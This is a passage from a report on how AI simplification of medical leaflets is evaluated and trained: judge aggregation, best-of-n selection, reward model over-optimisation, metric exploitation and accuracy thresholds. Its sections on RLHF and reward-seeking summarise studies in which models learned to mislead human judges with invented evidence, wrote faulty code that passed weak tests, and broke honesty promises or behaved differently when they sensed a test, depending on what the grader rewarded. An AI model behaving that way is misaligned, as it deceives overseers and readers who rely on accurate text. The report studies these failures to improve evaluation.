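2. Calculate how closely each pair of judges agrees after allowing for all the other judges. The result is a table of numbers called the precision matrix, Θ.
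3. Split this table into two parts, Θ = S − L. S consists mostly of zeros and captures direct links between particular judges, such as two models from the same family. L captures patterns that run through many judges and therefore probably come from shared hidden factors.
4. Treat the strongest factor in L as quality and the others as confounders.
5. Combine the scores, giving each judge a weight based on its link to the quality factor.

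Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 fairly small models as judges. One of their datasets, ASSET, contains simplified sentences that people rated from 0 to 100. CARE's scores differed from the human ratings by 27.6 points on average, compared with 31.2 for a majority vote and 33.7 for a simple average. CARE's error is still too large for it to be used to choose between two reasonable versions of a leaflet.

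CARE also reduced the effect of superficial changes but didn't remove it. When researchers added a fake citation to an answer, its score changed by 0.23 points on a ten-point scale with CARE and by 0.33 points with a simple average. Adding emojis and extra formatting changed the score by 0.38 points with CARE and by 0.51 points with the average.

The fourth step is the riskiest for simplified text, because it assumes that quality is the main thing the judges' scores have in common. If all the judges respond more strongly to a confident tone than to accuracy, CARE will treat confidence as quality and correct for accuracy as though it were the bias. Where the assumption may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest having people rate a small set of texts, then choosing the factor that agrees best with their ratings. To measure accuracy, those ratings have to come from experts who compared each text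 with its source. If they came from readers' preferences, CARE would select whatever readers like, including reassurance that the source doesn't support.

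## Choosing and training models without rewarding inaccurate text

If a hospital generates 16 versions of a leaflet and publishes the one patients rate highest, or trains a model to write what patients like, the ratings determine what later patients read. If readers tend to prefer inaccurate text, the hospital will then tend to produce it. When 200 patients rate a finished leaflet, by contrast, their ratings don't change the text.

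### Picking the favourite of several versions

Suppose a model writes several versions of one leaflet, and both reader preference and accuracy follow bell curves across them. The average effect of publishing the favourite is then simple to calculate:

expected change in accuracy = ρ × eₙ

Here ρ is the correlation between preference and accuracy, and eₙ is how many standard deviations the most preferred of n versions is above the average preference. eₙ is about 1.03 for 4 versions and about 1.77 for 16. With a correlation of −0.2, picking the favourite lowers expected accuracy by 0.21 standard deviations for 4 versions and 0.35 for 16. With a correlation of +0.2, expected accuracy rises by the same amounts.

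These shifts may sound small. To see what they mean for patients, suppose that the least accurate 40% of versions contain a serious error:

| Versions to choose from | Favourite has a serious error, correlation −0.2 | Favourite has a serious error, correlation +0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 48% | 32% |
| 16 | 54% | 27% |

If a hospital generates more versions of a leaflet and picks the one readers rate highest, even a weak correlation between ratings and accuracy can make the result more or less accurate, so the hospital needs to know first whether that correlation is positive or negative. It has to compare versions of the same source, because across different leaflets, easy topics might earn both better ratings and fewer errors, even if readers of any one leaflet prefer the version that leaves out the risk. An evaluator would need about 190 versions, each rated by readers and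 checked by experts, for an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of −0.2 from zero.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

Asking readers about every version is expensive, so developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two texts people would prefer. They can use it to pick the best of n outputs, or in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The second approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

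A reward model predicts readers' preferences imperfectly, and optimising against it exploits its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this in 2022 with GPT-3 models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score increasingly overstated the quality.

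For picking the best of n, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

R = d(α − βd)

The distance d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where all the benefit is gone. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.4 for 16 versions and 2.4 for 1,000. Distance grows slowly with the number of versions, so a hospital that chooses among a handful is optimising only gently.

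The fall in the gold score indicates that the small reward models differed from the gold one by more than independent, bell-shaped noise. With only that noise, the gold score would have kept rising, as in the benign case of Goodhart's law.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance, so a hospital with a few hundred patient votes probably shouldn't train one. Penalizing a model for moving too far from the original, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

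The goal in this experiment was to produce texts that readers preferred. A developer who over-optimised in the same way could detect the problem by asking readers to rate the new texts, because they would like them less. But new ratings can't reveal a loss of accuracy that readers don't notice.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens in that case. They distinguished between whether an answer is correct, whether a person under time pressure thinks it is correct, and the automatic reward that imitates that person's judgment during training. They trained two small models from 2023 and had people judge the outputs before and after training.

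LLaMA-2-7B answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In one set-up its reward model had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and in another from votes on the website now called Arena. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program. Correctness barely changed in any set-up, but approval rose:

| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
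|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions: Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wrong answers became more convincing after training. When both the original model and the Arena-trained model were wrong, people accepted 46.7% of the original model's answers and 70.2% of the trained model's. The trained models cherry-picked or made up evidence, built consistent but untrue arguments, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests the judges thought of.

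The judges had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), so more time might have reduced the effect. The programming reward was also deliberately weak, because Wen and colleagues had noticed that people rely on a few simple tests. But these judges had the source in front of them and earned more for correct verdicts, advantages that patients rating a leaflet don't have.

The models are old, so this is best read as an early demonstration. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem can go beyond learning a persuasive style. It studies reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what they want.

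The researchers changed the models' beliefs to separate what the grader rewarded from what OpenAI's leadership preferred. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that contained no safety training. They trained some copies further on invented documents which stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. They trained others on documents that stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

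The late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when it expected the grader to reward completion and 9% when it expected the grader to reward honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy's honesty therefore depended much more on what it expected to earn a reward. Across 14 sets of coding tests, copies from later in training also sided more with the grader.

These were unreleased copies working on code, so the study doesn't show that a released model would slant a medical leaflet in the same way. But it does give evaluators a reason to be careful with test conditions, because a model that has learned to satisfy accuracy graders might write accurately when a prompt mentions a check and less accurately otherwise. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a stated grader preference as a test and changed their answer. Evaluators should therefore have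 experts check texts produced in the hospital's ordinary workflow, with its ordinary prompts.

### Training on a difficulty score

Developers of simplification systems often skip readers and optimise an automatic measure. The oldest candidates are readability formulas. Flesch reading ease, for instance, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Version A of the drug trial ("The drug cuts heart attacks by a quarter and is a safe option") has 13 words and 16 syllables and scores about 89. A more accurate sentence, "The drug may cut heart attacks by a quarter but may double serious bleeding", scores about 72. It loses points mainly for "double", "serious" and "bleeding", the words that warn of the harm. Swapping the numbers in Version B for people who bled on the drug and on placebo would not change its score.

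A Dale-Chall score, which uses a list of familiar words, is harder to improve by splitting sentences, but it doesn't measure whether a familiar word is accurate.

A trained difficulty scorer has the same weakness. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) used one to train YandexGPT-5-Lite, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write for foreign learners of Russian. They targeted levels on the CEFR, the European scale of language ability from A1 (beginner) to C2. The model wrote up to seven versions of each text, and the scorer estimated the difficulty of each. For A1, the easiest version was labeled "preferred" and the hardest "rejected". Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, then trained the model to make preferred versions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

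No reader helped choose the pairs, and the choice didn't depend on accuracy. By the scorer's estimate, the best version of the trained model produced A1 text every time, compared with 8.5% of the time for science texts before training. But human raters gave the A1 texts only 3.53 out of 5 for adequacy, which covered missing information, changed facts and unsupported additions. The A2 texts, one level up, scored 4.75 for science and 4.87 for educational material.

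One source stated that researchers took 500 photographs, whose low quality limited the information they could provide. The A2 version kept the number. The A1 version, in translation, reads "The scientists took many photos. The photos are bad." In another example, a sentence about the high price of urban land became "The city is expensive." Both results are easy to read, but the sentence about the city makes a different claim from its source.

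Raters saw only 20 texts per level and none from the untrained model, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from training and how much from the difficulty of writing for beginners. Mustakova and Sorokin warn that a model can overfit to a scorer used for both training and testing. The choice of preference pairs also affected the results. In one configuration, the most difficult version counted as preferred for B1, the level above A2. DPO taught that model to overshoot, and it hit B1 in 10% of science texts, down from 74%.

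### SARI and LENS as targets

SARI, the standard score for simplification, compares a system's output with the source and with one or more simplifications written by people. It gives credit for the words and short phrases that the system added, kept or deleted when the human writers did the same, then averages the scores for the three operations. The human versions therefore set the standard. If their writers left out the bleeding, a system gets credit for leaving it out too. If they kept it, a system that swaps the two bleeding counts still matches nearly every word.

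SARI also proved easy to exploit in practice. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used it to train IberianLLM-7B. Before training, the model often kept writing until it reached the length limit. These overlong texts often scored higher than the same texts cut short, because the extra words gave more chances to match the human version. Without a correction, training would have taught the model to write overlong texts.

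The team added two penalties. An exact copy of the source lost half a point on a scale from 0 to 1. If the output exceeded the human version by more than five words, the team multiplied the reward by

exp(−4 × extra words / words in the human version)

The length penalty leaves about 14% of the reward when the human version has 20 words and the output has 30. The runaway texts almost disappeared, and the score on a set of expert Catalan simplifications rose from 43.31 to 44.50. However, the penalty applies only to texts that are too long, so it does not penalize a short text that leaves out a risk. Nobody checked the trained model's outputs for accuracy.

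SARI sometimes penalizes heavy deletion only slightly. In *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, a system built on Llama 3.3 70B cut abstracts to 28% of their length, too short to preserve the facts. It still scored 43.96, while the best system for whole abstracts scored 48.85. The entry ranked 20th among those for whole abstracts, so the score did reflect a problem, but a gap of five points doesn't suggest that most of the text was missing.

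The same team's sentence-level entry, which used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 47.43. The system wrote five versions of each sentence and picked one with a weighted score: 40% for keeping the source's words, 25% for a suitable length, 20% for shorter words and 15% for words common in Cochrane summaries. Favoring the source's words is a sensible precaution, but no part of the score measures whether the meaning is preserved. In a sentence of 20 different words, dropping "not" reduces word-keeping's contribution to the score by 0.02 points.

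LENS is a newer metric trained on people's ratings of simplified sentences, which should help it identify good paraphrases that share few words with the human version. It could also repeat the raters' mistakes. If they missed errors in confident text, a model trained to score well on LENS might learn to write confidently. Evaluators can check for this by planting errors, as with any other metric. *Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) points out that both LENS and SARI need simplifications written by people for comparison, and few languages have enough of them.

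### What happens without a reward for meaning

Jeong and colleagues avoided the need for human simplifications by combining three automatic rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model, to simplify encyclopedia articles in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese for learners at a chosen level. The rewards worked as follows:

- *Vocabulary* was the share of content words at or below the learner's level, compared with the original text.
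- *Meaning* came from an entailment model, which compared each source sentence with up to four simplified ones. A pair scored 1 if each side implied the other, 0.5 if only one implied the other, and 0 otherwise.
- *Coherence* was an LLM judge's score for natural wording.

The final reward was a weighted sum in which vocabulary counted twice as much as each of the others. To find out what each part contributed, the team trained further models with one reward missing:

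| Rewards used in training | Vocabulary | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Without meaning | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Without coherence | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Without the meaning reward, vocabulary improved by another 8 points, but the meaning score fell by 27.9 points, well below the untrained model's score. Coherence didn't change, so the texts read as smoothly as before. A team that monitored only vocabulary and fluency would have considered this the better model.

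The experiment clearly shows that training degrades whatever qualities the reward leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the full system's texts are accurate, because the meaning score came from the same kind of check that served as the reward, and no person assessed the results. In one of the team's own examples, the simplified text describes the Challenger disaster, in which an astronaut died, as "the Space Shuttle Challenger problem".

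Like other entailment checks, the meaning reward also penalises true explanations. A pair with an added definition scores only 0.5. A sentence that drops a detail also scores 0.5, whether the detail is a city or a risk. This matters for patients because the reward does little to encourage explanations of terms and doesn't favour keeping serious facts over trivial ones.

### Weighted sums

An evaluator who measures accuracy, comprehension and preference separately needs a way to decide using all three. The most common choice is a weighted sum. Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification*, ranked 20 teams this way. Matching the target reading level counted for half of the total, similarity in meaning to the teachers' simplifications for a third, and similarity to the source for a sixth.

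When scores are added together, a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another. Suppose two leaflets each make 20 claims. The first scores 80 for readability and has one false claim, that the drug is safe, so its accuracy is 95%. The second scores 70 and has no false claims. With equal weights, the leaflet with the false claim scores higher, at 87.5 to 85. Accuracy would need more than two thirds of the weight to reverse this. If both leaflets made 40 claims and the first still had only one error, accuracy would need more than 80%. The weight needed rises with the number of claims, so no fixed weight is safe for leaflets of every length.

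If errors are graded by seriousness, the false claim can lower the accuracy score by far more than a twentieth. Training methods usually need a single number, and a developer can also calculate it by multiplying instead of adding, as Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues did with their length penalty. If any serious error multiplied the reward by zero, a text containing one would earn no reward, however appealing it was.

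The winning team in the competition generated versions with several models, including GPT-5, and chose among the versions by reading level and similarity in meaning. The competition ranked teams on the same kinds of measures, so the win partly reflects how well the team optimised for them. Alva-Manchego and colleagues conclude that current systems are beginning to saturate the available metrics.

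### A threshold for accuracy, then preference

Under the second approach, a text must pass an accuracy check before reader preference counts. A text fails if the checker finds a serious error, however much readers like it. Reader preference can still favour texts with errors that the checker missed.

Suppose that 40 of 100 versions contain a serious error. The checker catches 80% of the faulty versions and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones:

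| | Before the check | Pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously faulty | 40 | 8 |
| Good | 60 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 62 |

Of the 62 versions that pass, 8 (about 13%) are still faulty. That is much better than 40%, and it would be the hospital's chance of publishing a faulty version if it picked one of the 62 at random.

But the hospital asks readers to choose. In the earlier invented example, readers preferred a warm, inaccurate text to a plain, accurate one 66% of the time. If the 8 faulty versions had the same advantage over the 54 good ones, a single reader choosing a favourite from all 62 would pick a faulty one about 22% of the time. Averaging many readers' votes would make a faulty winner almost certain, because it would remove the random variation that sometimes favours a good version but keep the faulty versions' advantage.

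Generating more versions of a leaflet increases the risk that a faulty one reaches the readers. Each version has an 8% chance of being faulty and passing anyway, so the chance that at least one does is 28% with 4 versions and 74% with 16.

A hospital can do several things about this:

- It can keep the number of versions small.
- It can add a second check. If this also caught 80% of faulty versions and rejected 10% of good ones, about 3% of those that passed both would be faulty. This assumes that the two checkers miss different errors, which two similar LLM judges may not.
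- It can have an expert check the readers' favourite claim by claim before publication. Checking one leaflet thoroughly costs much less than checking 16, and it covers the text that patients will actually read.

The same problem arises if a developer uses an accuracy checker as a training reward, because the model can learn to make the errors that this checker misses. The developer should have a different checker, preferably a human expert, score the model's output at several points during training, without using those scores as a reward. Training should stop if these accuracy scores start to fall while the reward is still rising.

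### Reporting each measure separately

The third approach is to keep the measures separate. For each system, an evaluator reports the share of texts with a serious error, the comprehension score and the share of readers who preferred its texts. This can't pick a winner automatically, so it is no use for choosing among thousands of outputs. It suits a hospital choosing between two or three systems, because the people responsible can see what they would give up with each one.

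The SimpleText competition at CLEF, a European forum for testing language technology, has moved part of the way towards this, after its organisers noticed that many entries added material. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* that 17 of 36 entries in 2024 had added whole unsupported sentences to at least 10% of their inputs, and 7 had done so for at least half. One system simplified an abstract about enlarging digital images and added that the methods could help people with mental health problems. Vendeville and colleagues call the usual measures "blind" to such additions.

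The 2026 competition, described in *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)* (2026), therefore has one task for simplifying text and another for identifying and avoiding invented content. The first task ranks entries by SARI. In the second, teams detect and classify errors such as repetition and unsupported additions in machine-written sentences.

The split has made the problem visible, but the second task mainly ranks error detectors and doesn't give each simplifier a separate score. A team can come top for simplification without anyone reporting how often its texts contain unsupported claims. In 2025, the organisers invited teams to submit simplifications with and without a safeguard against invented content, which comes closer to what a buyer needs to know, but they received only four entries.

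Automatic labels for unsupported text should also be used with care. In 2025, the organisers marked a sentence as spurious if more than 10% of its words had no counterpart in the source. This rule also flags good paraphrases and helpful explanations, and it marked about 90% of the test sentences as spurious.

### Must easier text be less accurate?

Githinji and colleagues write that earlier research has persistently found a trade-off between readability and accuracy, but they argue that a model tuned to follow instructions can limit this trade-off. They gave Mistral-Small 3 24B a detailed prompt and no further training. They found that its texts beat the human experts' simplifications on four of six readability formulas and matched them on BERTScore, at 0.91. Qwen2.5 32B, which they classify as a reasoning model, did about as well on readability but reached only 0.89 on BERTScore.

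This evidence is weaker than it looks. The four formulas that favoured Mistral depend mainly on sentence length and the use of long words. On Dale-Chall, its texts scored about three school grades harder than the experts'. Mistral also kept more of the source's vocabulary than the experts did, so some of its similarity to the source may have come from simplifying less. BERTScore barely changes when a number in the text is changed, so Mistral could match the experts' score while making serious errors more often. The comparison between model types uses only one model of each type, and the two also differ in maker and size.

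The training experiment by Jeong and colleagues is a better argument against a forced trade-off. Their full system scored 17 points higher than the untrained model on vocabulary and 11 points higher on meaning. In English it also beat GPT-5.2 on both, with 81.6 against 71.0 for vocabulary and 80.8 against 76.1 for meaning. It was trained on the measures used in the comparison, though, while GPT-5.2 received only a prompt and ran without extended reasoning. Still, both scores rose with training, so improving one doesn't always lower the other. The untrained model was evidently losing meaning without making the text more readable.

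The conflict probably becomes real at the lowest reading levels. Someone who knows a few hundred words can't read an exact account of a drug trial, however skilled the writer. The Russian texts fit this pattern. Human raters gave them nearly full marks for adequacy at A2 and B1, but much lower marks at A1. Jeong and colleagues found that meaning was preserved only slightly less well at their two easiest levels, with a score in English of 78.1, compared with 80.8 across all levels. But they measured this with the same kind of check they had used in training, so the human ratings deserve more weight.

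A hospital can find out where simplification starts to conflict with accuracy in its own texts by having a model simplify the same reports to three reading levels and asking experts to count the serious errors at each level. If the count jumps only at the easiest level, the hospital can use the middle level for most patients and offer the easiest version alongside a conversation in which a nurse or doctor explains what it leaves out.
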